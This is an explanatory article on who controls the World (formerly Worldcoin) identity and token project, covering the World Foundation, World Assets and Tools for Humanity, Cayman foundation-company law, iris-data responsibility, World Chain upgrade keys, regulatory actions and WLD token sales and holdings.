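# Who controls World: the World Foundation, World Assets and Tools for Humanity

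## What are the World Foundation, World Assets and Tools for Humanity?

World, called Worldcoin until October 2024, is an identity and payments project that gives people a digital proof that they are a unique human. The proof is a credential called World ID, which is stored on a person's phone and lets them show a website or app that they are a real person without giving their name. Most people get one by visiting an Orb, a device that photographs the face and eyes. According to World (2025), the Orb tells people apart without identifying them. In many countries, new users also receive WLD, the project's cryptocurrency, which has an initial supply of at most 10 billion tokens. The protocol is the shared software and rules for issuing and checking World IDs and for distributing WLD.

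World ID now has uses well beyond handing out tokens. Abrams (2026) reported in *World launches World ID suite for banks* that the project had released a version for financial firms. It combines an identity wallet with a tool for spotting deepfakes on Zoom calls and a way for people to let an AI agent present their credentials. World named several design partners but no bank that had started using the product.

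World is a project, not a company. Three organizations are behind it: an American technology company, a Cayman Islands foundation and a token issuer in the British Virgin Islands.

### The three organizations

Sam Altman, who also runs OpenAI, founded Tools for Humanity (TFH), the first of the three organizations, in 2019 with Alex Blania and Max Novendstern. WorldDAO's *Governance*, which reproduces a chapter of the project's 2023 white paper, describes TFH as a Delaware corporation with headquarters in San Francisco and a wholly owned German subsidiary, Tools for Humanity GmbH. TFH is a for-profit company owned by its shareholders and backed by venture capital firms. Its stated mission is "to build a more just economic system". It developed the Orb and World App, the phone app in which users keep a World ID and their tokens. Biometric Update's *World rebrand comes with governance shuffle,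 promise of decentralized ownership*, an article from the time of the renaming, reports that TFH still owns and operates the app. TFH also supplies software, hardware manufacturing and logistical support.

The World Foundation was formed on 31 October 2022 as the Worldcoin Foundation. It is legally an "exempted limited guarantee foundation company" in the Cayman Islands. "Exempted" means that it does business mainly outside the islands. "Limited guarantee" means that any members promise a fixed sum towards the company's debts instead of buying shares. A "foundation company" exists for stated purposes and may have no owners. The World Foundation calls itself "memberless", with no owners or shareholders, and has a board of four directors. It says it aims for fairer and more inclusive institutions of governance and of the digital economy, and that its job is to be steward of World until the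 network can support itself.

World Assets Limited is a British Virgin Islands business company that issues and distributes WLD, including the large share set aside for users. It existed by the time of the 2023 white paper. The World Foundation is its sole member (owner) and sole director. World Assets therefore has no separate board, and the Foundation's directors make its decisions. The two are distinct for liability and regulation, but they are nearly one body in terms of control. World Assets also bears sole responsibility for the project's white paper, and the Foundation states that no authority in the British Virgin Islands, the European Union or elsewhere has reviewed or approved it.

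| | Tools for Humanity | World Foundation | World Assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | For-profit corporation | Foundation company, limited by guarantee | Business company |
| Place | Delaware; headquarters in San Francisco | Cayman Islands | British Virgin Islands |
| Formed | 2019 | 31 October 2022 | By 2023 |
| Owner | Its shareholders | None | World Foundation |
| Main role | Develops the technology, runs World App | Steward of the protocol | Issues and distributes WLD |

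### How a company can have no owners

The Foundation is the unusual one of the three, and much of the argument about who controls World depends on what the Foundation's legal form requires. The Cayman Islands' *Foundation Companies Act (2025 Revision)* (2025) sets out the rules.

Ordinary company law applies to a foundation company, with some changes. The company needs a memorandum, the founding document that states its objects (its purposes), and articles, which contain its internal rules. Directors manage it. It must always have a secretary who holds a Cayman licence or permission to provide company management services, and its registered office is at the secretary's business address. The company may not accept a gift of assets until the secretary has confirmed that there appears to be no objection under the laws on money laundering and terrorism.

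The memorandum must also forbid dividends or other distributions of profits or assets to members "as such". This ban is all that "non-profit" legally means here, and it is a fairly weak restriction. The company's objects need not benefit anyone else. Conyers (2024), a guide from an offshore law firm, lists acting as a holding company or an investment company among lawful objects, and the Act's model constitution includes both. A member may still receive reasonable pay as a director, or do business with the company on arm's-length terms.

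The ban matters even less for a company without members, since it has nobody to apply to. It does not stop the company from paying suppliers, including those with close ties to it. For example, Crowdfund Insider's *World Foundation Remains Focused on Building WLD-Native Economy Across World Protocol* reports that the Foundation announced a transfer of 93.7 million WLD to TFH for completed project milestones. The Act's ban does not cover such a payment because TFH, though a for-profit company, is not a member of the Foundation. Under a separate rule, no foundation company may dispose of assets if that would leave it unable to pay its debts as they fall due. A director who knowingly allows this commits an offence.

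A foundation company without members usually had some when it was incorporated. Mourant's *Cayman Islands foundation companies* explains that a company can dispense with its members after incorporation. Under the Cayman Islands Act, the memorandum must permit or require the change, and the company must continue to have at least one supervisor.

A supervisor can be a safeguard, but need not have any power or duty to supervise. The term covers anyone who is not a member but whom the constitution (the memorandum and articles together) allows, without conditions, to attend and vote at general meetings. Unless the constitution rules it out, directors may be supervisors, and they may be the only ones. The Act therefore allows a memberless company with no outside oversight of its directors. It also allows one with an outside supervisor who can inspect the books and demand explanations. How much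 outside oversight a foundation has depends on its articles and on whom it has appointed.

The constitution can also give almost any power to almost anyone, including founders and outsiders. Under the model constitution attached to the Act, which companies may adopt or ignore, the founder can appoint and remove directors and supervisors and can have the company wound up. The founder owes no duty in using these powers and may use them for personal benefit. A company on that model could truthfully call itself ownerless while one person controlled it. This is not evidence that the World Foundation works that way, but the fact that it is memberless, and so has no owners, does not establish who controls it.

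### Who can sue, and who can see the accounts

Anyone with an ordinary legal claim against a foundation company, such as an unpaid supplier, can sue it. The company is a legal person and, as Conyers notes, can sue, be sued and hold property.

Suing over how the directors run the company is much harder. By default, duties under the constitution are owed only to the company. "Interested persons" can enforce the directors' duties on the company's behalf. These are members, supervisors, people with a right to become either, and anyone else the constitution names. A beneficiary, meaning someone who stands to gain from the company's work, is not an interested person unless the constitution says so, and has no rights over the company's management or assets.

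Under the Cayman Islands Act, a foundation company has a duty to carry out its objects (its stated purposes) only if its memorandum expressly declares that duty and designates people who can enforce it in court, or a way of designating them. If either is missing, nobody can sue the company for failing to pursue its objects. Whether anyone could hold the World Foundation to its stated aims therefore depends on the wording of its memorandum.

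The Cayman Grand Court can appoint or remove directors if the company has too few of them or they stop dealing with its business. It can also appoint or remove supervisors if they are missing or not doing their job. If the company's objects become impossible, unlawful or obsolete, the court can rewrite the constitution to fit the company's general intent, or wind the company up. But the people who may apply to the court are mostly insiders: interested persons, the company itself or its directors and officers (depending on the problem), the secretary, and others whom the constitution authorises. A World ID holder who thought the directors were neglecting the project could not apply unless the constitution authorised them to.

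Directors must give reports, accounts and explanations to an interested person who asks in writing, unless the constitution provides otherwise. *An overview of Cayman Islands foundation companies*, a guide by the law firm Carey Olsen, confirms that only interested persons have a right to this information. The Act does not require a foundation company to publish its accounts, but the company can choose to, and its articles can require it to.

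World says its WLD token "distributes ownership of the network to every human", but the token does not give holders ownership of the Foundation, which has no owners. Buying or receiving WLD also does not make someone a member or an interested person under the Act. Any rights that token holders or World ID holders have over the Foundation must come from its constitution.

### Why Cayman, and why a second company

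The arrangement is common for token projects. The WorldDAO copy of the 2023 white paper quotes a description of it as "one of the most often used, and internationally recognized structures" for decentralized blockchain projects. The paper gives five reasons for the choice: separate legal personality, limited liability, tax efficiency, help in complying with rules on virtual assets, and suitability for long-term community governance.

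The first two reasons are practical. A group that makes decisions by voting on a blockchain (a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO) is not automatically a legal person. It may be unable to sign a contract or register a trademark, and its participants may be personally liable for its debts. The white paper notes that in most legal systems somebody has to hold the trademarks, copyrights and domain names. A foundation company can hold them and does not need shareholders, who might one day want a return.

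Appleby's *Cayman Islands Foundation Companies Guide 2025* (2025) explains that a foundation company with exempted status can apply for an undertaking that protects it from changes in Cayman tax law for up to 30 years. Carey Olsen (2022) called the Cayman regulatory framework "clear and favourable" and said venture capital investors already know the form. Both firms sell foundation company services, so such praise is weaker evidence than an independent assessment would be.

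Carey Olsen's *British Virgin Islands digital assets* (2025) says the territory is popular with token issuers because its 2022 statute on virtual asset businesses does not currently regulate primary issuance, the first release of tokens by their issuer. Creating WLD in a British Virgin Islands company keeps that step outside the statute. It also gives the Foundation some protection, because an owner's liability for a limited company's debts is normally limited. The Foundation keeps the stewardship role and full control of the issuer.

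The last of the white paper's reasons, fitness for community rule, bears most on who controls World. The white paper argues that a memberless foundation can gradually pass decisions to token holders or World ID holders by taking instructions from them. The law allows this, since a foundation's constitution can give powers to people who are neither members nor directors. But Carey Olsen, writing about crypto projects in general, sees "almost no limit" to how such a foundation might be structured. The same Act would therefore permit a foundation that answers to its founder as well as one that answers to millions of users.

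The white paper calls the Foundation "an independent entity", and it is independent in the sense that it is a separate legal person and TFH owns no part of it. The Act sets no further test of independence. It neither bars a supplier's founders, investors or employees from sitting on the board nor requires a majority of outside directors. Directors still owe duties to the company, but few people can enforce them. Whether the Foundation is independent of TFH in practice therefore depends on its people, contracts and money.

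### From Tools for Humanity's project to "World"

The main dates, mostly as the organizations themselves give them, are these:

- **2019:** Altman, Blania and Novendstern found TFH. It develops the Orb and World App and supports a test phase that lasts several years.
- **31 October 2022:** The Worldcoin Foundation comes into being in the Cayman Islands.
- **Before late July 2023:** TFH hands the protocol to the Foundation, along with patents and other intellectual property.
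- **24 July 2023:** Worldcoin launches to the public, and WLD begins trading on exchanges outside the United States.
- **October 2024:** Worldcoin becomes World, and the Worldcoin Foundation becomes the World Foundation.

The Foundation was less than nine months old when it became steward of a working system that TFH had spent years building. Public descriptions of TFH changed later. After the renaming, Biometric Update reported that TFH, "until recently, acknowledged as its parent company", now asked to be credited as a "contributor".

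The old label was wrong under company law, at least once the Foundation had no members, because a parent company owns or controls the membership of its subsidiary. The new label is legally safer but makes it much less clear who does the work. The legal structure predated the 2023 launch, so the request didn't change what TFH owned, only how it wanted others to describe it. The press has not entirely followed the request. Two years later, Abrams still called TFH "the main developer behind World" in a report on a product that Blania, TFH's chief executive, had presented on stage.

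## Who runs the protocol, and how independent is the Foundation of Tools for Humanity?

On paper, the World Foundation runs the protocol through a board of four directors, which includes neither Sam Altman nor Alex Blania. The Foundation lists the directors as Chris "W" Waclawek, Phillip Sippl, the company Weinberger Ventures GmbH, and an unnamed professional director based in the Cayman Islands. Pascal Weinberger, the sole director of Weinberger Ventures, represents the company on the board.

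The membership seems to have been stable. Biometric Update reported the same four members in October 2024, and the Foundation's page still listed them in February 2026. They also appear in *White paper drafted under the European Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation* (2025), a disclosure document that Crypto Risk Metrics, a Hamburg compliance company, filed so that the Kraken exchange could list WLD in the European Union. The filing is not an independent check, because the company took the names from the project's white paper and the Foundation's articles. Even with those documents, it could list the fourth member only as an "unidentified professional director".

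### The directors and whoever appoints them

There is very little evidence about whether any director has worked for Tools for Humanity (TFH). Biometric Update found an entry on Crunchbase, a business database, that calls Waclawek "an Executive at Worldcoin". Worldcoin was the name of the whole project, so the entry could refer to TFH, the Foundation or the project in general. The outlet found almost nothing about Sippl except that he is German, and only a vague LinkedIn line about Weinberger. The Foundation's page has no biographies and doesn't state the directors' outside interests.

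Biometric Update also complained that no board member has demonstrable expertise in ethics, philosophy, sustainability or governance. That may be a fair criticism of the board's quality, but it has little to do with independence, since a board of ethicists could depend on TFH just as heavily. It would be more useful to know whether any director holds TFH shares, is paid by TFH or hopes to work there.

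Weinberger Ventures, a company, holds a seat on the board, so whoever controls the company could presumably send a different person without the Foundation changing its list of directors. There is no sign that this has happened.

Who can appoint and remove the Foundation's directors matters more than who the directors are. The current articles, which the Foundation filed on 12 February 2025, should specify who has this power. The Foundation's public description of the board doesn't identify who has it, or name a supervisor. A memberless company must have a supervisor, who in this case could be one of the four directors, someone from TFH or an unconnected professional.

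Besides choosing the directors, a founder can lawfully keep the power to amend the governing documents and approve distributions, according to Conyers' *Guide to Cayman Foundation Companies* (2024). The Foundation would be close to a subsidiary in practice if TFH or its founders held these powers, but separate from TFH if an unconnected person did. Someone does have the power to amend its constitution. Mourant explains that a foundation company can amend its constitution only in the way the constitution authorises, and the Foundation restated its articles in early 2025. It already described itself as memberless by then, so there were no shareholders to vote on the change.

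### What the Foundation owns and what TFH operates

A board can only use the powers its organization has. The table shows separately who holds the formal right over each part of the system and who runs it.

| Lever | Who holds the formal right | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, brand and domain names | World Foundation | World Foundation manages and licenses them |
| Licence for Orb designs | World Foundation | TFH develops the Orb |
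| Permission to add Orbs | World Foundation | World Foundation |
| Orb manufacture | Open to other companies in principle | TFH |
| Data controller for TFH-built Orbs | TFH | TFH |
| World Chain upgrades | Keyholders of an account labelled "Alchemy" | The same keyholders |
| World App | TFH | TFH |

The WorldDAO copy of the 2023 white paper lists the property TFH transferred: smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), the software kit developers use to add World ID to their products, patents on the Orb's design and on iris recognition, brand assets, domain names and social media accounts. If TFH and the Foundation fell out, TFH could not carry on under the World name with the patented device unless it had kept a licence.

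That exception could be large. The white paper's governance chapter does not set out the terms on which TFH uses the patents it gave away. A short licence that the Foundation could cancel would give the Foundation real leverage, but a permanent and exclusive one would leave it with little more than legal ownership of the patents.

The Foundation has also published much of the technology. It released the Orb's hardware designs under a "Responsible Use License", which forbids misuse, and made several core software projects public. Blockworks' *Worldcoin continues gradual open sourcing by sharing Orb core code* reports that the project later released the Orb's main application and the code that stores its private keys, with some redactions. It had already released the iris recognition component.

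Open code helps outsiders check how the Orb works, and it would save a second manufacturer some effort. That manufacturer would still need the Foundation's approval to join the network, because the Foundation manages the permissions for adding Orbs. The white paper calls this the ability to "whitelist" the organizations that supply them.

This is probably the Foundation's strongest formal power over TFH, as it could in principle refuse to admit new TFH Orbs. In practice, how credible that threat is depends on whether there is a good alternative to TFH's Orbs. In 2023 TFH developed and produced the Orbs, while several organizations around the world operated them. Later that year, Blania and Remco Bloemen, then the Foundation's head of protocol, described to Fortune (2023) a "not-so-distant future" in which TFH would be one of many Orb makers and developers could offer ways to verify people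 without iris scans.

In its privacy policy, in force since 25 July 2026, Tools for Humanity (2026) still says only that other companies "can build" apps and Orbs, and it names no company that builds Orbs. If TFH is still the only company making Orbs at scale, refusing TFH's Orbs would mainly stop the Foundation's own network from growing.

TFH still owns and operates World App, which was never part of the handover. Under the July 2026 policy, TFH collects users' information, such as IP addresses, device details and wallet addresses. It cannot read their chat messages and does not hold their wallets' private keys. Users can choose a "compatible application" from another company instead, so TFH has no formal monopoly on apps either.

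Control of the app may matter more later. The white paper proposes that people should one day take part in governing the network through the same app they use to access it. If that app were World App, users would vote on the Foundation's purchases from suppliers, among other things, in an app owned by one of those suppliers, Tools for Humanity.

### Who is responsible for the iris data

In data protection law, the data controller decides why and how personal data is used, and a processor follows the controller's instructions. The 2023 white paper names the Foundation as the controller for personal data collected through Orb sign-ups after the launch. It lists this role, the patents and the power to admit Orbs among the things that had moved to the Foundation.

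TFH's own policies now assign the role of data controller to TFH. It published the first version of its *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2025) on 19 December 2025. The 13 January 2026 version, *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2026), states that TFH collects the data from an Orb scan, and only to verify the person's World ID. The July privacy policy names the German subsidiary, Tools for Humanity GmbH, as controller for people in the European Union, the United Kingdom and European Free Trade Association countries, and the American parent as controller for everyone else. It does not name the Foundation as a joint controller.

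To see how much this role involves, it helps to follow a scan through the system as TFH describes it:

1. The Orb photographs the person's face and eyes, and software on the device checks that this is a living human rather than a picture or a deepfake.
2. The Orb turns the eye images into an iris code, a mathematical representation of them.
3. It splits the iris code into encrypted shares and distributes them among independent computers, which compare them with the shares of earlier users without putting any code back together.
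4. It sends encrypted copies of the images, the code and the shares to the person's phone, and deletes its own.

According to the policy, TFH handles the raw data for seconds and keeps none of it. Universities and other trusted parties store the shares, which TFH says nobody can link to an individual. TFH does not say in the policy who chooses those parties. Whoever does also has influence over the network, which relies on the parties to tell whether a person has signed up before. Users can also choose to let their Orb images help train the models behind World ID, which gives TFH data that a rival manufacturer would have to collect itself.

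The policy applies to Orbs "built by TFH", so responsibility for the scan seems to follow the manufacturer, and another company's Orbs would presumably have another controller. This is sensible, because the company that designs the device decides much of how the scan works. But it also means that TFH, at least for its own Orbs, now holds one of the four assets it was supposed to have handed over according to the white paper.

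### The keys to World Chain

World Chain, the project's own blockchain, launched in October 2024 and gives priority to transactions from people with a World ID. It is a rollup, which means it processes transactions separately and posts the data to Ethereum, a larger blockchain. Contracts on Ethereum hold the funds that users move from Ethereum to World Chain, so whoever can rewrite those contracts has great power over the chain.

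L2BEAT, a research group that tracks such networks, reports in its assessment *World Chain* that that power belongs to an account labelled "Alchemy Multisig 1". Alchemy is a blockchain infrastructure company, and a multisig is a shared account that needs signatures from several keyholders, in this case any three of eight. Those three can upgrade the chain's core contracts with no delay, so users would have no time to withdraw their money before an unwelcome change took effect. L2BEAT rates the risk as critical because a malicious upgrade could be used to steal funds. It puts the value on the chain at about $368 million.

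In late June 2026, L2BEAT recorded that the account required five signatures out of eight. Over the summer, its keyholders lowered the threshold to three of eight, or 38%, on World Chain and on other chains that use the same account. L2BEAT expects a properly constituted security council, a group it trusts with instant upgrades, to have at least eight members and require more than 75% of them to sign.

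Other parts of the chain are also centralized. A single operator proposes new blocks, and only approved accounts can post the updates that users need to withdraw. If those accounts stopped working, withdrawals would freeze. Users have some protection against censorship because they can submit transactions through Ethereum, and the chain must include them within about 12 hours. L2BEAT calls World Chain "not even a Stage 0 project", below the first step on its scale of decentralization. The group stresses that its stages measure maturity, not security.

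Neither TFH nor the Foundation appears by name among the chain's keyholders in L2BEAT's account. This complicates the usual argument about which of the two is in charge, because a third company, Alchemy, seems to have the most direct technical power over the chain. The label does not identify the eight keyholders or show whose instructions they follow, though, and some of them could work for TFH or the Foundation. Alchemy may well be a contractor that makes changes when its client asks.

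L2BEAT's assessment covers the blockchain but not the contracts that record World IDs, which have their own keys. The Foundation's ownership of the smart contracts doesn't establish who holds those keys either, because one party can own the copyright in a program while another has the password needed to change it.

### What regulators decided

Regulators have had reason to ask which organization is responsible for the project, since they need to know which one to fine or order to make changes. South Korea's privacy commission held both the Foundation and TFH responsible despite their separation, and fined them in September 2024. That December, Bavaria's data protection authority ordered changes to the way the project deletes iris data. The authority has jurisdiction because TFH's German subsidiary is in Munich, and TFH names the authority as the subsidiary's lead regulator.

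Both decisions predate the policies in which TFH takes responsibility for Orb scans, so they are a poor guide to who would be held responsible for a scan made today.

The Philippine privacy regulator acted more recently, in October 2025. Biometric Update's *World to appeal Philippine order to stop collecting biometric data* reports that the regulator found undue influence, excessive data collection and a lack of transparency, in breach of the country's 2012 Data Privacy Act. The regulator seems to have objected mainly to paying people for their iris scans. Jose Amelito Belarmino, a deputy privacy commissioner, argued that people who sign up because of the payment have not freely consented.

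Biometric Update describes the offer of payment as TFH's decision, though the tokens legally come from World Assets, a British Virgin Islands company that belongs to the Foundation. This is the outlet's description, and the order may word it differently, but it shows how hard the formal division is to see from outside. Someone who queues at an Orb in Manila uses a TFH device and receives tokens from World Assets, probably without having heard of either company.

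### Could the Foundation manage without TFH?

Those who doubt the Foundation's independence can point to its history and its size. TFH created the project and is still its main supplier. *World Foundation*, a profile on the recruitment site Built In, lists ten employees. The profile is not very reliable, as it says the Foundation was founded in 2019, the year TFH began. If the number is roughly right, the Foundation can supervise contracts and award grants, but it cannot build Orbs or maintain an app for millions of people.

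The project replies that the Foundation has separate governance, owns the transferred assets and has opened much of the code. Separate governance means that TFH's board cannot give the Foundation orders under company law. But the argument is incomplete as long as the public description of the Foundation omits who can replace its directors. The assets and the open code are better evidence of independence, because they would let the Foundation hire another supplier without starting over.

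The project's leaders have at times made more modest claims. In Fortune's account of the 2023 interview, Blania and Bloemen looked forward to a time when decisions would "no longer be concentrated in Tools for Humanity, or even the Worldcoin Foundation". The words are the magazine's paraphrase and so are limited evidence, but they suggest that TFH was still making many of the decisions several months after the white paper presented the Foundation as the independent overseer.

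If the Foundation wanted to replace TFH, it would keep the brand, and it could license the Orb patents to another manufacturer and approve the new devices. It would have to find engineers who could fill in the redacted parts of the code, persuade people to move from World App to another app, and agree with the new manufacturer on who would be responsible for the scans. None of this looks impossible, and the formal rights seem to allow most of it, but it would probably take years, and TFH would know that in any negotiation.

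TFH also depends on the Foundation. Crowdfund Insider reports that the Foundation is responsible for funding the project's operations, pays costs in WLD where it can, and has paid TFH this way. Because the Foundation controls both these payments and the admission of new Orbs, it has some leverage over TFH, even if TFH is its only serious supplier. How much leverage depends on how badly TFH needs the tokens, since it also has venture capital funding.

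TFH's layoffs in June 2026 provide weak evidence of how much the Foundation depends on it. If the Foundation could easily do TFH's work itself or buy it elsewhere, the layoffs would have been a natural time to move some of that work. But under the privacy policy that took effect in July, TFH still ran World App, built Orbs and acted as controller for the scans. The Alchemy account carried out a major upgrade to World Chain on 25 August, so at least one part of the system can keep going with help from another company. The evidence is weak because TFH may have kept the engineers the Foundation relies on, and a few weeks is a short time to change the supplier of a device as complicated as the Orb.

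## Who controls the WLD tokens and the money raised from them?

The World Foundation's directors control most of the undistributed WLD. They decide how to allocate the 75% of tokens set aside for the community, and World Assets, the Foundation's subsidiary, issues and distributes those tokens. The other 25% is for insiders: Tools for Humanity (TFH), its investors, and the team that first developed the project.

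Crypto Risk Metrics took the current split of the 10 billion tokens from the project's white paper in October 2025. The launch figures come from CoinDesk's *Worldcoin Releases Tokenomics, Report Geofenced for Some Countries* (2023).

| Group | Share at launch | Current share | Current tokens | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 75% | 75% | 7.5 billion | None |
| Team | 9.8% | 11.1% | 1.11 billion | +130 million |
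| TFH investors | 13.5% | 13.6% | 1.36 billion | +10 million |
| TFH reserve | 1.7% | 0.3% | 30 million | −140 million |

The TFH reserve, which the company keeps for its future needs, shrank by 140 million WLD, and the team and investors together gained the same amount. TFH most likely used the reserve to pay staff and, to a much smaller extent, investors. TokenRadar, a token data site, mentions only that the project disclosed small adjustments in 2024.

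The project made a bigger change before the launch, when it raised the insiders' share from 20% to 25%. It said that building the network had been more "complex and costly" than expected and that market conditions were hard. The increase took 500 million tokens from the community's share, more than three times as many as the later change moved.

### How much the community has received

All 7.5 billion of the community's tokens existed before the launch, according to CoinDesk. A project representative said the Foundation aimed to give 6 billion of them to users over 15 years. The white paper describes the other uses as an ecosystem fund and network operations, so the 1.5 billion tokens left for them cover some of the project's running costs.

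Users own only the tokens they have received. The rest of the community share is more like a budget, which the Foundation must spend in line with its articles.

At most 143 million WLD, or 1.4% of the total, was in circulation at launch. Users who had signed up early could get 43 million, and the project lent 100 million for three months to market makers outside the United States. Market makers are trading firms that keep offers to buy and sell open so that others can trade. DL News reports that most of the market makers could buy the tokens at a strike price of between $2.48 and $3.12.

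Critics objected that such a small float made the whole supply look more valuable than it was. Fortune's launch-day report gave a price of $2.76 and a market value of $296 million, but at that price all 10 billion tokens would have been worth $27.6 billion. The critics expected the large number of tokens released later to destroy WLD's value. The price did fall, to about $0.37 by July 2026, though new supply is only one possible reason.

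About 3.5 billion WLD were in circulation by July 2026, based on dividing the token's market value by its price. The data company Tokenomist counted a similar number, 3.41 billion, as unlocked. Both totals combine the tokens of users, insiders and buyers, so they don't show how much of the promised 6 billion has gone to users.

If 3.5 billion WLD were in circulation, 6.5 billion were not, and insiders could own at most 2.5 billion of those. By this rough estimate, the Foundation still controlled at least 4 billion undistributed community tokens, which is more than half the community's share and more than all the WLD in circulation. The Foundation can't sell them all at once, because the community's tokens unlock over 15 years.

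### Lock-ups and the limit on new tokens

A lock-up is a period in which token holders may not sell their tokens. Under the launch terms, investors and the team could not sell any of their tokens for the first year. The tokens would then unlock over the next two years, and all of them would have been unlocked by July 2026.

The current schedule is longer. In July 2026, the asset manager Grayscale applied to launch an exchange-traded fund that would hold WLD. Sandmark's *Grayscale Seeks First US Worldcoin ETF Despite Token's Steep Losses* (2026), citing the fund's prospectus, reports that insiders' tokens unlock a little every day and that nearly all will be free by about July 2028. Some insiders' lock-ups must therefore have been extended by around two years. The extension helps other holders by spreading out insiders' sales, but it also means the launch terms were not final.

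The flow of tokens onto the market was due to slow by 43% on 24 July 2026, from about 5.1 million WLD a day to 2.9 million. Eightco (2026), a listed company with large WLD holdings, attributes this to the schedule in the original white paper. crypto.jobs' *World Project Slows WLD Token Unlock Schedule by 40% Beginning July* (2026) presented the slowdown as a new plan. Eightco is probably right about the date, because the insiders' original lock-ups would have ended that month, but the size of the drop must partly reflect the later extension.

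Nobody can create any WLD beyond the first 10 billion until 24 July 2038, 15 years after the launch. TokenRadar reports that the token's smart contract enforces this limit. After that date, whoever governs the protocol may let the supply grow by up to 1.5% a year, instead of the default of zero, and decide who gets the new tokens.

The inflation limit does little to protect today's holders from dilution, because so many existing tokens have yet to reach the market. Inflation of 1.5% would add 150 million WLD in its first year. Even at the slower rate of 2.9 million a day, releases of existing tokens add more than a billion a year, or about 30% of the July 2026 circulation. For now, the release schedule and the Foundation's treasury decisions matter far more to holders than the limit.

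### The token sales

The Foundation pays for much of its work by selling WLD. It has announced three large sales since May 2025:

| Sale | Buyers | Tokens | Price | Raised | Share of initial supply | Lock-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz, Bain Capital Crypto | 117 million | About $1.15 | $135 million | 1.2% | None |
| March 2026 | Four undisclosed buyers | About 239 million | $0.27 on average | $65 million | 2.4% | Six months for $25 million worth |
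| July 2026 | Pantera Capital, Bain Capital Crypto, Eightco, Selini Capital, Susquehanna Crypto and others | About 142 million, if sold at the market price | Not given; market price about $0.37 | $52.5 million | About 1.4% | 12 months |

World Assets made the first sale at the market price to pay for expansion in the United States and elsewhere, FXStreet (2025) reported. The buyers were two venture capital firms that were among the project's earliest backers. According to Digital Money Box's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin Raises $135 Million*, the Foundation stressed that the sale was a purchase of tokens at no discount and "not a venture round". The buyers could resell the tokens immediately.

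The March 2026 sale came around the time WLD hit a record low. World Assets sold twice as many tokens as in 2025 for less than half the money. TokenPost's *World Foundation Raises $65M in WLD Token OTC Sales* reports that the Foundation confirmed the totals but chose not to name the buyers or give the size of each deal. The Foundation said the money would go to core operations, research and development, making Orbs and developing the wider ecosystem. TFH makes the Orbs, so it presumably receives some of this money.

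Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, led the July sale. The Block's *World Foundation raises $52.5 million in WLD token sale with one-year lockup* (2026) reports that the Foundation plans to use the money to expand World ID for organizations, consumers and AI agents. The article doesn't give the sale price, but buyers often get a discount for accepting a lock-up. If these buyers did, the Foundation sold more than 142 million tokens. The Foundation called the deal a "first close", which suggests more could follow, but a spokesperson declined to comment on further sales.

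On that estimate, the three sales totalled about 498 million WLD, or 5% of the initial supply. If all of it came from the 1.5 billion community tokens not meant for users, the Foundation has sold a third of that pool. It also pays suppliers in WLD, including the 93.7 million it announced for TFH. When the price falls, the Foundation needs more tokens to cover the same budget. At the March 2026 price, raising $135 million would have taken nearly 500 million WLD instead of 117 million.

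The Foundation has raised slightly more than half of the project's known funding by selling WLD, without giving up any ownership. The Block puts the money from WLD sales at $252.5 million, including the July sale, and TFH's equity funding at roughly $240 million. Token buyers get no equity in TFH, and the Foundation says the tokens sold in July carry no "rights to profits or returns".

### The Eightco investment

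Eightco Holdings was a small American e-commerce company until it announced in September 2025 that WLD would be its main reserve asset. Sandmark's *Eightco to Adopt Worldcoin as its Main Treasury Asset, Raising $270 Million* (2025) reports that Eightco sold about 171 million new shares at $1.46 each for $250 million and received another $20 million from BitMine, a company that invests in crypto. Eightco's shares rose from $1.45 at the close on the Friday before the announcement to as high as $83.12 on the following Monday.

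Chowdhry (2025) reported in *Eightco*, when the deal closed, that the Foundation was among the buyers of the new shares. World Assets' *Schedule 13D* (2025) gives the details. American law requires this form from investors who acquire more than 5% of a listed company's shares. World Assets signed the purchase agreement on 8 September and two days later bought 16,438,356 shares at the same price of $1.46 each, for about $24 million. This was 9.06% of Eightco. The money came from "proceeds of sales of cryptocurrency assets".

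World Assets and the Foundation report that they share the power to vote and sell the shares. In practice, the Foundation's directors make those decisions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accepted the form on 24 November 2025, according to the data site PortfolioSavvy, 75 days after the purchase. The public had known since September that the Foundation was an investor, but the form gave the size of its stake.

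Eightco, meanwhile, bought WLD with a target of 800 million tokens, 8% of the initial supply (Eightco, 2025). By early July 2026 it held 283 million, about 8.1% of the WLD on the market and, it said, the largest publicly disclosed position. It then bought more in the Foundation's July sale, which brought its holdings to nearly 302 million, less than half its target.

A critic could see a conflict of interest in the Foundation's dealings with Eightco. The Foundation sold crypto, used some of the proceeds to buy shares in Eightco, which planned to buy WLD, and later sold WLD to Eightco. Eightco's purchases could raise the price of WLD and so the value of the Foundation's remaining tokens. In the July sale, the Foundation had reason to want a high price as the seller and a low one as an Eightco shareholder. The price wasn't published, so outsiders can't tell whether Eightco got a good deal.

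In the Schedule 13D, World Assets and the Foundation say they invested to help the World community grow and to hold shares in Eightco. They reserve the right to talk to Eightco's management, propose changes to its board, and buy or sell shares, but report no current plans for a takeover or similar change. This language is fairly standard for a Schedule 13D.

The Foundation supplied about 9% of the $270 million invested in Eightco, and other investors supplied the rest. That small share also weakens the suspicion that the Foundation was secretly buying its own token, and it doesn't give the Foundation control of Eightco. This seems more like a conflict of interest than evidence of manipulation, and the Foundation could reduce the conflict a good deal by publishing the terms of its token sales to Eightco.

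The stake has done badly as an investment. Eightco's shares closed at $0.58 on 20 July 2026, which would make World Assets' shares worth about $9.5 million if it still has them all. Eightco still listed the Foundation as a backer that month. The 9.06% figure is probably out of date, because Eightco bought back more than 25 million of its own shares in the month before 3 September. If World Assets kept the same number of shares and Eightco's total didn't otherwise change, the stake rose to about 10.5%.

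Eightco's value has also come to depend less on WLD. Its 302 million tokens were worth roughly $112 million at July's price, less than a third of the $391 million in assets it reported. It held more in cash than in WLD, and its other investments included about $90 million of indirect equity in OpenAI, which Sam Altman also runs.

### How concentrated the holdings are

Grayscale warns investors in its prospectus that the 100 largest WLD wallets held about 90% of the circulating supply, Sandmark reports. That is more than 3.1 billion of the 3.5 billion tokens in circulation. A few large holders could therefore move the price sharply by selling, and Grayscale's proposed fund could become another large holder if it attracts enough money.

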